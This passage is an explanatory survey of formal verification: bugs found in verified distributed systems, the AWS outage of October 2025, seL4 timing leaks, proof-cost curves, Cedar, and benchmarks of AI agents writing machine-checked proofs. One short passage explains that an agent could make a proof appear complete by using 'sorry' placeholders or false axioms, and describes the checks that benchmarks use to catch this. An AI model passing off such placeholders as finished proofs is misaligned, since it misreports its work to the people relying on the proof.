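Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such failures in three research systems whose developers had proved properties of the code as well as the design. IronFleet and Verdi each keep identical copies of a service on several machines so that the service survives a crash. Chapar stores values under keys and is designed to provide *causal consistency*, meaning that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

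The team read the source code and specifications and guessed what might be missing. They tested the servers with a *fuzzer*, a tool that made the network and disks misbehave in ways the operating system allows, for example by delivering a message twice. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

They found 16 bugs. Eleven involved the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a proved program to the operating system and the network.

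| System | Lines of code and proof | Bugs in the shim layer | Bugs in the specification | Bugs in the verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, although the team spent more than eight months searching specifically for protocol bugs. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, and each system had at least one. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

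### A false assumption: messages that arrive only once

Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network. Its shim layer, however, sent updates between servers by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, duplicate or reorder messages. The team built a test in which this mattered:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
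3. The network delivers A's first update again, and a server applies it again.
4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key, then looks up the first key and gets "NA".

C can see the reply but not the request that caused it. The server checked that everything an update depended on had already arrived, but an old update also passes that check. The developers answered that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model describes. They suggested several repairs, such as giving up UDP or adding acknowledgements, but had not yet made them when the study appeared.

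Verdi's developers had made assumptions about size that failed when a replica fell behind. A replica that had missed about 200 requests received them all in one message, which overflowed a buffer and crashed the replica. The developers noticed this themselves and enlarged the buffer. When a replica was about 2,500 requests behind, the message exceeded the UDP size limit and the sending server stopped answering its clients, so the developers improved the handling of that error. The team then found that a replica more than 500,000 requests behind would crash the sending server. This time the crash was in code generated from the proved program. The proof did not cover memory use, and a function called itself once for each missing entry until it ran out of stack memory.

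IronFleet's developers had proved that every message fits into a UDP packet, and IronFleet was the one system with no shim-layer bugs.

### An unstated property: handling each request once

When a reply gets lost, the client sends its request again. The server must recognise the repeat, or a request to add 1 to a counter will add 2. IronFleet's server did recognise repeats, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues turned this off by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. They also combined IronFleet's specification with the one for its example counter and proved that the result allowed a single operation to leave the counter at any value.

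The developers replied that they had known about the omission. The specification required *linearizability*, which roughly means that the copies behave like a single server, and in their understanding this doesn't include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the source code saying so. The released server worked correctly, but the proof would still have passed if someone had later broken this feature. A programmer who understood linearizability differently might also have relied on exactly-once handling, which the specification didn't guarantee.

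### A wrong specification: an assertion that could not fail

Chapar's developers also checked small client programs. In one, a user stores a photo and then the post "Uploaded". Another client reads the post and, if it is "Uploaded", fetches the photo. Under causal consistency the photo must be there, so the program should report a fault if the photo is empty.

The assertion tested whether the *post* was empty. The program only reaches that line when the post reads "Uploaded", so the assertion could never fail, and the check would have passed on a store that lost the photo. Fonseca and colleagues proposed a patch that changes "post" to "photo" in that line, and the developers agreed to apply it. The researchers' own testing tools, which detect 13 of the 16 bugs, do not detect this one.

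### A faulty checker: a verifier that approved everything

IronFleet is written in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier passes mathematical questions to a separate prover, Z3. A build tool called NuBuild runs the verifier on each file and reads its output. The verifier printed the number of errors on one line and, if Z3 had crashed, reported the crash on a later line. NuBuild stopped reading after the error count. A crashed prover finds no errors, so NuBuild treated the file as verified and went on to build the program.

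The team noticed this because the prover could not start in the copy of IronFleet they had downloaded. The developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so NuBuild accepted any program without warning, even one that asserted a falsehood. Anyone who ran this package would have received the same result, so agreement between users was no evidence that the result was right. The developers replaced the libraries and made NuBuild look for the crash message first.

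A related bug made Dafny report success when a user interrupted it. Neither bug was in the part of the tool that reasons about proofs. People can guard against such faults with little effort by regularly giving the tool a program that it must reject.

### Slowdowns that outlast their cause

Amazon's engineers knew of a property that they could not usefully specify. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* describes a server that slows down briefly, causing clients to time out and resend their requests, which slows the server further.

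Suppose a server can handle 100 requests per second and receives 80. Each client waits one second for an answer and then tries again, up to three attempts. If the server stops for five seconds, at least 400 requests are waiting when it resumes, which is four seconds' work. By the time the server reaches a new request, its client has sent it three times and given up. The server therefore receives 3 × 80 = 240 requests per second, the queue keeps growing, and the answers go to clients that are no longer waiting. To end this, operators must cut new requests from 80 per second to about 33, since 3 × 33 is just under 100.

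Every part of this system works as designed, and the server eventually answers every request, so the liveness property holds. Engineers could write a limit on response time as a safety property, but the Amazon team considered this unrealistic. The disks, operating systems and networks they use do not guarantee such a limit, and a brief delay is not an error. In 2015 they knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that a tool could predict a long, severe slowdown.

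Researchers now call these *metastable failures*. A trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and the system stays there after the trigger is gone, until someone intervenes. By 2025, Brooker and Desai ranked them among the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems and wrote that they do not fit neatly into the categories of safety and liveness. AWS engineers had increasingly turned to *discrete-event simulation*. The simulation jumps from one event to the next, such as an arrival or a timeout, and typically draws the timing of each at random. Engineers run it many times to estimate how often a service will answer within a given time. They can reuse TLA+ and P models for this, but they need to add rates and probabilities, which TLC's ordinary search ignores.

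There are too many combinations of settings and traffic to simulate them all. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) narrows them down with formulas from queueing theory before using simulators and then emulators of the service. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) represents a server by a model that moves between states at random, with rates adjusted to match a simulation. In its example, the server receives 9.5 requests per second, and once about 65 are waiting, timeouts and retries tend to make the queue longer. At 8 requests per second, even a full queue empties in a time proportional to its length.

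So what Amazon's engineers could not do in 2015 is now partly possible. But the answer depends on measured rates, and it can go out of date when traffic changes, even if the design stays the same. Brooker and Desai say the tools are still at an early stage, and *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) notes that engineers have no tools for these faults and failures comparable to those for deadlocks, in which processes wait for each other forever.

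### The US-EAST-1 outage of October 2025

A fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region, US-EAST-1, disrupted many AWS services for over fourteen hours, starting late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the disruption started in the software that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records. DNS translates a name into the numerical address of a machine, so if a record is empty, customers can't reach the database even though it is running.

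One component, the planner, regularly issues a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic and in what proportions. Three others, the enactors, work independently to put the latest plan into effect, so that updates continue if one of them fails. After applying a plan, an enactor deletes plans that are much older. On 19 October, this happened:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the active one, then fell far behind.
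2. The planner issued many newer plans, and another enactor applied the newest.
3. The slow enactor, whose check was by now out of date, overwrote the newest plan with its old one.
4. The fast enactor's clean-up found a plan many generations old and deleted it, although it was now the active plan.

As in the example of the lost increment, a process acted on outdated information. The record for DynamoDB in the region was left empty. The next plan should have repaired it, but no enactor could apply any plan because the active one was missing. Engineers restored the record by hand about two and a half hours later.

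The system that manages the physical servers for EC2, Amazon's virtual machines, then failed in a different way. It must keep renewing a *lease* on each server, and the renewals depend on DynamoDB. Many leases had lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It also fits Brooker and Desai's description of a metastable failure, because it continued after its trigger was gone, until engineers limited incoming work and restarted the system's machines. They had no established procedure for this, and it took them until 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

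#### Whether anyone had modelled the DNS system

AWS's summary doesn't mention formal modelling. In a talk at the company's re:Invent conference, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard said that the team had formal models of many other parts of DynamoDB but not of the part involved in the outage, according to an automatic transcript published by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The outage is therefore not a case of a system that passed a formal check and then failed.

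The team wrote a TLA+ model afterwards, with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. According to Howard, the model confirmed that the original design was correct, but the code had drifted from it in small details over the years. He concluded that a model written at the start would not necessarily have helped. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) makes the stronger claim that modelling at design time would not have caught the race, because the design did not yet contain it. Nobody has shown whether a model updated with each change would have exposed the race. Howard did say he wished they had modelled the system long before.

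The team also used Amazon Q to compare the model with the code that had been running that day. Some differences were only simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. After repairing the code, the team repeated the comparison and, according to Kazuya's transcript, used the result to decide that it was safe to switch the automation back on. This is weaker than a proof of refinement because it relies on an AI system noticing every difference that matters. Howard warned that the tool's output needs judgement. When it analysed the logs, it had pointed to an early effect of the fault instead of its cause. He didn't explain which details of the model and code had diverged, and Computer Enhance's *dynamodb dont leave me hanging* complains that the hour-long talk spent twelve seconds on the bug.

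#### Models by outsiders

Within weeks, two outsiders had modelled the race from AWS's public description. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modelled one planner and two enactors in the model checker Spin. He stated the invariant that the active plan must never be deleted, and Spin found a violation. The slower enactor makes plan 3 active after the faster one has applied plan 4, and the faster one's clean-up then deletes plan 3. Younas fixed the model by making the critical steps uninterruptible.

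*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* started from ChatGPT's TLA+ translation of Younas's model. In that version, an enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in a single step, and checking found no race. The race appeared when the modeller split the work into three steps. The result depended on how finely the work was divided, which people choose before checking starts.

Younas points out that he had hindsight and no access to Amazon's internal design. The two models show that the events AWS described can produce the failure, but not that someone without that description would have thought to include the right steps.

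### Correct code that leaks secrets through timing

Functional correctness concerns what a program does and usually leaves out how long it takes. Suppose a program must compare a guess with a secret four-digit code and answer yes if they are equal and no otherwise. A natural implementation compares digit by digit and stops at the first difference. It can be proved functionally correct because it always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more of the first digits are right. An attacker who can measure this difference can find the code one digit at a time, in at most 4 × 10 = 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

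In seL4 the leak can occur without any mistake in the kernel's code. Suppose two isolated programs take turns on one processor and share its cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Program 1 fills the cache with its own data. Program 2 then reads one of two places in its own memory, depending on whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, which pushes one of two pieces of program 1's data out of the cache. On its next turn, program 1 times its reads of both pieces, and the slower read shows which piece was pushed out and therefore whether the bit is 0 or 1.

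The kernel has done everything its specification requires. No program used a capability it didn't hold, and program 1 read only its own memory. The refinement proof compares what programs can observe in the detailed and abstract systems, but those observations do not include the time on a clock. seL4's confidentiality theorem has the same documented limit, so the code's specification leaves this property unstated, but not by oversight.

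Clearing the cache between turns would close this route but would reduce speed somewhat. To prove that no such route remains, people would need a model of everything in the hardware that affects timing. Manufacturers don't always publish that information, as the case of Arm's instruction timings showed.

### Does a proof only move the errors into the specification?

The seL4 paper concedes that a proof does not remove errors in the specification, but argues that whole classes of bugs disappear and that the remaining errors are in a shorter, simpler text. The project's record supports the claim about bugs, since correcting the typos and outdated checks among the 144 defects in the C code did not create matching errors in the specification.

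Fonseca and colleagues also argue that verification provides redundancy. A component with a proof can violate a property only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier that makes the check miss it. IronFleet had a gap in its specification, but its code handled repeated requests correctly, so no client got a wrong answer. The redundancy is weaker when both mistakes come from the same misunderstanding. If an engineer misreads a railway rule and writes both the specification and the code accordingly, the two will agree and the proof will succeed.

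False statements in a short specification are also easier to find than missing ones. Fonseca and colleagues were looking for faults in IronFleet's specification, but even to them it was not obvious at first that it did not require requests to be handled exactly once. They therefore built a tool that makes random changes to the code, such as removing a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds after a feature has been removed, the specification never required that feature. In three IronFleet functions that the team had selected, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the handling of repeated requests while still passing verification. This method can show that the code does more than the specification requires, but it cannot find something people need that both leave out.

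The seL4 team's reply does not cover false assumptions, because these are often not in the specification. Most of the 16 bugs arose where verified code met the network, the disk or the limits of memory. The code at these boundaries, called the shim layer, was typically only a few hundred lines, which is small enough to test thoroughly, and tools built by Fonseca and colleagues detected ten of its eleven bugs. But they concentrated on the source code and specifications of the three systems, and they acknowledge that they may have missed faults elsewhere in the trusted base. Leaks through the processor's cache are even harder to find by review, because seL4's abstract specification does not describe the cache behaviour that causes them.

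## What made these systems specifiable

Many of the faults around these proofs lay at the boundary between the specified and unspecified parts. Most software has no specified part. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, looks back on twelve years of research in the field and describes its practical impact as very limited apart from "islands of success". He gives three examples, including seL4. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny, the language of the IronFleet system, and report that programmers seldom use such verifiers in real projects because of the effort. Both are specialists' judgements without a count of projects.

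The metro line, the kernel and the cloud services are therefore exceptions. Eight features recur in the accounts of them, though no case has all eight.

| Feature | Line 14 | seL4 | Amazon's TLA+ and P models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small critical part, separate from the rest | Separate but not small: 86,000 lines of Ada | Yes: 8,700 lines of C, with drivers outside | Partly: engineers model one algorithm of a much larger service |
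| Narrow interface | Yes, for the section computer: train positions in, targets out | Yes: six system calls | No: services exchange many kinds of message, and the modeller picks some |
| Discrete state, little concurrency | Yes: one task every 360 milliseconds | Yes: one processor core, interrupts mostly off | Discrete state, but many machines act at once |
| Environment whose events people can list | Mostly, including trains that don't report their positions | Yes: interrupts, faults, and anything a program can do to its own memory | Partly: crashes and lost messages, but not long slowdowns |
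| Specification much shorter than the code | Unclear: the 115,000 lines of B include the refinements | Yes: about a third of the C code | Yes: 102 to 939 lines per component |
| Stable requirements | Yes: reportedly version 1.0 for over two decades | Mostly | No: teams change designs and run the checker again |
| Someone with authority to say what is correct | Yes: RATP | Yes: the kernel's designers | Yes: each service's engineers |
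| Failures costly enough to pay for the work | Yes: collisions | Not at first: research funds paid | Yes: lost customer data |

Only the row on authority has a plain "yes" for all three systems. Most of the gaps are Amazon's, and its engineers also settled for a weaker check than a proof. Line 14 and seL4 had little concurrency and fairly stable requirements, and in both cases people proved things about code or something close to it. Low concurrency and stable requirements therefore seem to matter more for proving than for specifying.

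### Keeping the kernel's work in order

The seL4 project shows why concurrency makes proofs so laborious. Klein and colleagues consider three pieces of code, A, X and B, that run in that order. Normally A only has to set up what X needs, and X what B needs. If an interrupt may arrive at X, A must also set up what every interrupt handler needs, and every handler must leave the system in the state B needs. A kernel that allows interrupts anywhere has this problem at every point in its code.

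Keeping interrupts off throughout would remove the problem but could leave a device waiting a long time, so the kernel runs with interrupts off and checks for waiting ones at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it abandons the current operation, returns to its outer boundary, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation. No code is left suspended partway through, so nobody has to prove that the handlers preserve the state it depends on.

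Almost all operations are short enough to need no such points. The exception is destroying an object, which can take any amount of time. The kernel records its progress in the last remaining capability for the object, so a restarted deletion resumes from there. If another thread tries to delete the same object in the meantime, it continues the same deletion.

### Who decides, and for how long

The designers of a storage system choose whether a read may return an old version of an object. Amazon stopped allowing this in S3 in 2020, which gave the engineers a new property to check. On Line 14 of the Paris Métro, RATP and the certification authorities could reject a supplier's interpretation of the requirements.

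A specification has less authority when it relies on a term that people understand differently, as IronFleet's did with linearizability. The developers had to decide what the term covered, because no proof could settle that.

An old objection to formal verification is that programs change. In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, whom Donaldson quotes, granted that a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program that would never change, but "real-life programs need to be maintained and modified". They saw no reason to expect the second verification to be easier than the first. The record since then is mixed. Re-verifying seL4 after the addition of reply capabilities took a lot of work for so small a change, but far less than starting again.

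Engineers can also make a program more stable than its surroundings, as Line 14's designers did by keeping the track and train data outside the proved program.

### Specifiable by nature or by design

One explanation for the successes is that some domains suit formal specification. Isolation between programs is one, because "this program may not change that memory" refers only to things inside the machine and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Donaldson gives another example from his new project, Keystone, which aims to verify the software that runs large language models. This software is large and full of optimisations, but its specification is unusually clean, since the model computes its next token (a word or part of a word) as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. Someone still has to decide how much rounding error is acceptable, because computers get slightly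 different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order.

Domains also set limits that redesigning the software can't remove. For example, Amazon's response times and seL4's timing leaks both depend on equipment that the engineers don't control.

The other explanation is that engineers made these systems specifiable, and seL4 provides the most evidence for it. Its designers left device drivers outside the kernel, except a timer driver that produces regular ticks. They also left out the policy for allocating memory. The kernel checks that a new object lies within free memory and overlaps nothing else, while ordinary programs decide how to divide the memory. The proof therefore covers the allocation mechanism but not whether the policy is sensible.

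Klein and colleagues admit that moving the policy out of the kernel does not remove the need to trust it, because any system that depends on a memory manager still depends on it after the move. The move does let people verify the manager separately, relying on what they have already proved about the kernel.

AWS did something similar when it put virtual machine isolation into the small Nitro Isolation Engine. Railway engineers changed the requirement itself, specifying an order to brake instead of a limit on the train's actual speed.

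Some of the choices that helped the seL4 proof were made for other reasons. Earlier kernels in the same family, called L4, already ran mostly without interruption because this made them faster on average. The memory scheme was meant mainly to guarantee how much memory the kernel would use. The team also had a head start because its field had already built simple kernels to make them fast and small.

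A system's domain largely determines whether anyone can state the requirement in terms of things the system can observe and control, while its design largely determines how much there is to state and prove. Arguments about whether software "can be specified" often treat these as one question, and the history of kernels shows why that is a mistake.

### UCLA Secure Unix and other kernels that stalled

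In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles tried to verify the kernel of UCLA Secure Unix. Like the later seL4 team, they aimed mainly for functional correctness and used refinement as their method. According to Klein and colleagues, the UCLA team finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs in five person-years. The team concluded that reasoning about invariants dominated the proof effort, as the seL4 team found thirty years later.

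So the UCLA researchers could mostly specify what their kernel should do, but they did not finish the proofs. If all five person-years had gone into proofs, finishing the rest at the same pace would have brought the total to 25 person-years, not far from the 20 that seL4 took. This comparison is rough, since some of the time went into the specification and the remaining proofs may have been harder.

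The Provably Secure Operating System, another project of that period, focused on the formal design of a kernel and never completed any substantial proofs about code. A later project, KIT, completed its proofs, but its kernel was highly idealised and consisted of 320 lines of artificial assembly code. Researchers could complete proofs only for systems much simpler than real ones.

All of these systems were kernels, so the domain can't explain why seL4 succeeded where the others stopped. Design may explain part of the difference. The simplifications that UCLA needed for its proofs made its kernel about ten times slower, whereas seL4 was nearly as fast as competing kernels. But Klein and colleagues attributed much of the difference to tools. In the 1970s, computer support for proofs was rudimentary, and even pointers caused serious trouble. All three successful cases also had something missing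 from the table of features, a tool capable of the check they attempted. Without one, a project could stall even if it had every feature in the table.

### What a longer specification costs

Cutting parts out of a system reduces proof work more than one might expect, because proofs grow faster than specifications. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,018 lemmas from the seL4 proofs and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. Matichuk gives the details in *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018).

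For each lemma, the team counted the lines needed to state and prove it, including the other lemmas it relies on. They measured the size of the statement by counting the distinct definitions behind it. Suppose a statement mentions E, the definition of E mentions B and C, and the definition of C mentions A and B. Leaving aside logical symbols, the size is 4, because B counts only once. For each of six sets of proofs, they then fitted a curve of the form

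> f(x) = ax² + bx + c

where *x* is the size of the statement and *f*(*x*) is the number of lines of proof. For the invariants of seL4's abstract specification, the result was

> f(x) = 0.04325x² − 4.399x + 100.4

The main theorem in this set has a specification of size 949. The curve gives about 34,900 lines of proof for that size, and the actual proof has 32,214. For a specification half that size, the curve gives about 7,750 lines, less than a quarter as many.

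Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found in *Productivity for proof engineering* that effort in person-weeks grows in proportion to lines of proof. Together, the two results suggest that effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues found in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing* that the length of seL4's specification closely tracks the length of its code, so code size probably has a similar effect. By 2018 the proofs about seL4, a program of about 10,000 lines, had grown to more than 500,000 lines. Matichuk infers that ten times as much code would mean about a hundred times as much proof, or some 50 million lines.

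#### How far to trust the curve

The coefficient of determination, R², measures how well a curve fits, with 1 for a perfect fit. It ranges from 0.694 to 0.937 for the six sets, but these figures use an "idealised" size, which leaves out any definition that the finished proof never needed. Some lemmas about seL4's confidentiality mentioned the whole abstract specification, although they stated something quite general and had very short proofs. With those definitions included, R² for that set falls to 0.154. The idealised size is known only after the proof is finished, so a manager who wants an estimate before the work starts has only the size with everything included.

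The scale of the curve also differs greatly between projects. For a statement of size 500, the curve for seL4's invariants gives about 8,700 lines of proof and the curve for its integrity proof about 1,100, although both concern the same kernel. In a project on SAT solvers (programs that search for solutions to logical formulas), the coefficient *a* is nearly a hundred times larger than for the seL4 invariants. The evidence suggests that doubling a specification will probably make the proof about four times as long, but it isn't enough to budget a new project.

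The fit is probably also weaker than it looks. A lemma's line count includes the proofs of the lemmas it depends on, so large theorems share many lines and are not independent observations. Matichuk himself points out that no such rule can hold universally. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state but went unproved for more than 350 years, and a program whose correctness depended on it would be just as hard to verify.

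#### Comparing six verified systems

Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, uses the same result to criticise researchers' common practice of ranking verified systems by lines of proof per line of code. His microkerneldude blog post, *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), points out that strengthening the specification of a sorting program makes the proof longer even if the code stays the same. The post lists the sizes of six systems, two of them unnamed. The last column below divides the size of the proof by the square of the size of the specification, both in thousands of lines.

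| System | Code (thousands of lines) | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed system 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 14 |
| Unnamed system 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.1 |

People guided the proofs of the first three systems by hand, while automatic provers did most of the proving for the others. seL4 has three times as many lines of proof per line of code as SeKVM, but the two are about equal when proof size is compared with the square of the specification's size. Heiser has a stake in that conclusion, and six systems are too few to establish it.

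The table also weakens the case for one of the eight features, a specification much shorter than the code. The specification is longer than the code in the first unnamed system and about half as long in three others. A much shorter specification is easier for people to check against what they want, but proofs have succeeded without one.

#### Splitting a system into modules

If effort grows with the square of the specification's size, dividing a system into ten equal, independent modules reduces the total effort to a tenth, because each module takes a hundredth of the original effort. The actual reduction must be smaller, since the interfaces between modules also need specifications and someone has to prove that the modules work together.

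According to *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), seL4's cost per line is too high for most systems, and certainly for a complete operating system. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, therefore uses small modules with narrow interfaces and relies on seL4 to keep them apart, so that people can verify each one separately.

The kernel itself is hard to divide up in the same way. microkerneldude jokingly defines a microkernel as the black gunk that remains once the easy parts are gone. Almost everything in it is connected to everything else. Moving the drivers out made seL4 provable but left the most entangled part of an operating system inside. This suggests a limit to how far design can make a system specifiable, because at some point the remaining parts can't be separated.

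### Testing the list on Cedar

Cedar, the access-rule language that Amazon released in 2023, played no part in the list above. An application's developers use it to write rules about who may do what. When a user asks to do something, Cedar compares the request with the rules and answers "allow" or "deny". For a request *q*, the decision comes down to one line:

> allow(q) ⇔ (some permit rule applies to q) ∧ ¬(some forbid rule applies to q)

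If one rule permits staff to read reports and another forbids anyone but managers to read confidential ones, a staff member who isn't a manager is denied a confidential report because both rules apply. If there are no rules, every request is denied. The definition also implies that adding a forbid rule can never turn a denial into permission, since it can only make it harder to meet the condition that no forbid rule applies.

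Most of the features are present:

- Cedar takes the access decision out of the application's code and puts it in a separate component.
- The interface consists of one question and one answer.
- Rules can't contain loops or change any data, so each decision depends only on its inputs and always finishes.
- A wrong answer can expose a customer's private records, which makes the work worth paying for.

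Stability is the weakest match, because the language still gains new features.

The formula does not show what happens when a rule fails while Cedar evaluates it, for example because the rule compares a number with a word. Cedar's designers decided that Cedar should skip such a rule. Skipping a forbid rule may let through a request that its author meant to stop. Denying every request that meets an error would be safer, but one bad rule might then lock users out. The idea of access control does not settle which to do, so someone with the authority to decide had to choose. The designers also built a checker that looks for such errors before a rule goes into use.

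Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, then used random inputs to compare the production code with the model, much as they did for ShardStore. Going by the list, specifying Cedar should have been feasible, but this is an easy test, because Cedar's designers wanted a language that people could analyse and gave it several of the features for that reason. Its success is mainly further evidence that systems can be designed to be specifiable. The check also doesn't cover the rules that customers write, so if a hospital's rule lets the wrong people read its records, Cedar will apply that rule as written.

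AWS engineers used Dafny to prove the production code of a second authorisation engine. Dafny's automatic prover can fail on a proof that succeeded before, even if someone has only renamed a variable or reordered some assertions. Donaldson cites a report by the engine's engineers that this brittleness grew with the code until it delayed deployments. The proofs needed repair even if the requirements for access control were stable. Donaldson expects AI systems to take over some of this repair work.

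### The projects that nobody describes

A list of successful projects can show that a feature is unnecessary, because one success without it is enough. To show that a feature makes success more likely, we would also need to know how many failed projects had it, and failed projects rarely leave a record. UCLA Secure Unix is known because academics published their partial results and the seL4 team later included it in a survey of earlier work. A company engineer who gives up on a model after two weeks has little reason to tell anyone.

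The studies of effort have the same problem. All six sets of proofs that Matichuk analysed were complete, so the curve describes finished proofs and leaves out the work on abandoned ones. Four of the six also came from a single kernel. Surveys of users are affected too, since Mugnier and colleagues spoke to experienced Dafny users, which excluded anyone who dropped the language early. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how people build verified software, mentions a study that lists 30 open research questions about productivity in formal methods, so even specialists evidently knew little about how much effort the work took.

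The people who chose these projects also knew what to look for. The seL4 team picked a microkernel because its small size made a complete proof conceivable. Amazon's early users of formal specification had a particular algorithm that worried them, and usually a clear idea of what it must never do. Success rates among projects chosen this way are weak evidence of how well formal specification would work on other systems.

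There is also a bias in the other direction, because much unspecified software may be specifiable. The DNS software behind Amazon's outage of October 2025 had several of these features, including few components and a safety rule that is easy to state, yet the DynamoDB team had not modelled it. Engineers at Amazon used TLA+ largely on their own initiative, so whether a component got a model probably depended as much on who worked on it as on whether it could be specified.

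## AI agents that must prove their work meets a formal specification

Engineers could formally specify many systems but have not, partly because the work takes so long. AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, do a growing part of that work.

Writing formal proofs suits AI agents because a machine checks every attempt. The agent receives a formal specification or writes one, then writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. It runs a proof assistant, which either accepts the proof or returns errors and unproved goals. The agent revises and resubmits its work until the proof assistant accepts everything or the budget runs out.

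### What the agent has to satisfy

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, a benchmark of verified programs in Lean, illustrate the task with a bank ledger. The agent must write functions that create an account, look up a balance and report whether an account exists. One of the specifications, in simplified notation, is that for every account number *id* and every ledger

> accountExists(id, ledger) = false ⇒ getBalance(id, createAccount(id, ledger)) = 0

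Suppose the agent stores the ledger as a list of account numbers with balances, and *getBalance* returns the first match. If *createAccount* puts the new entry at the end of the list, the proof needs a lemma that the search passes over every earlier entry. If the agent submits the proof without this lemma, it gets the open goal back. It can then prove the lemma or change *createAccount* to put the new entry at the front. The proof becomes almost immediate after that change, because the first match is always the new entry. The seL4 team also changed code in places only to make its proof easier.

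This specification alone allows some bad programs. A *createAccount* that deletes every other account meets it. So does an *accountExists* that always returns true, because the assumption is then never satisfied and there is nothing to prove. Ye and colleagues made sure that several interacting specifications constrain each function in the tasks they derived from Python code.

An agent also needs a stricter stopping rule than "the file compiles". Lean, like Isabelle, lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. It also lets them add an *axiom*, a statement accepted without proof, and anything follows from a false axiom. *VeriBase* (2026), a project that builds libraries of reusable proofs, therefore checks its files for placeholders and new axioms. For work in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, also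 requires that no obligation silently disappear and that no proof step run forever.

### Single functions

A comparison in *P³* (2026) shows that benchmarks differ in how much the model has to write. In DafnyBench, for the language Dafny, and in AutoVerus and VeruSAGE, for the Rust verifier Verus, people supply the specification and the code, and the model writes only the proof. In Vericoding, which has 12,504 specifications across several languages, the model writes the code as well. In CLEVER and Verina, which both use Lean, the model must also write the specification. The language matters too, because in Dafny and Verus programmers annotate the code and an automatic prover tries to complete the proof, while proofs in Lean are usually more explicit.

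Agents now solve nearly all benchmark tasks that involve small functions with a given specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested models on 423 Lean specifications from the Vericoding benchmark. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them in a loop that allowed searches of Lean's mathematical library and up to 50 model calls per task. Most of the progress came from this loop. When Yao reran the benchmark's original procedure, without reasoning, newer closed models from American companies did about as well as older ones. In *VeriBase*, Claude Code running DeepSeek V4 Pro proved 3,835 of 4,191 tasks (92%). Most of these tasks were exercises of the kind programmers practise for job interviews.

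### Whole repositories

Real verified software consists of many modules, and a change in one can break proofs in another. Ye and colleagues therefore built 43 tasks from real repositories, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. Thirteen tasks come from projects already written in Dafny, Verus or Coq, and thirty from popular Python libraries. They count a repository as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because an unproved one may hide a bug. Each agent had 90 minutes.

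| Agent | Solved when writing code and proofs | Solved when writing proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning setting | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications when it also wrote the code. Repositories had an average of 63 specifications each, so the agent would have completed almost none of them if its failures had been spread evenly. The failures must therefore be concentrated in the hard repositories. Ye and colleagues report that the unproved specifications typically share a few invariants that the agent never found. People also spent most of their effort on invariants in the first stage of the seL4 proof.

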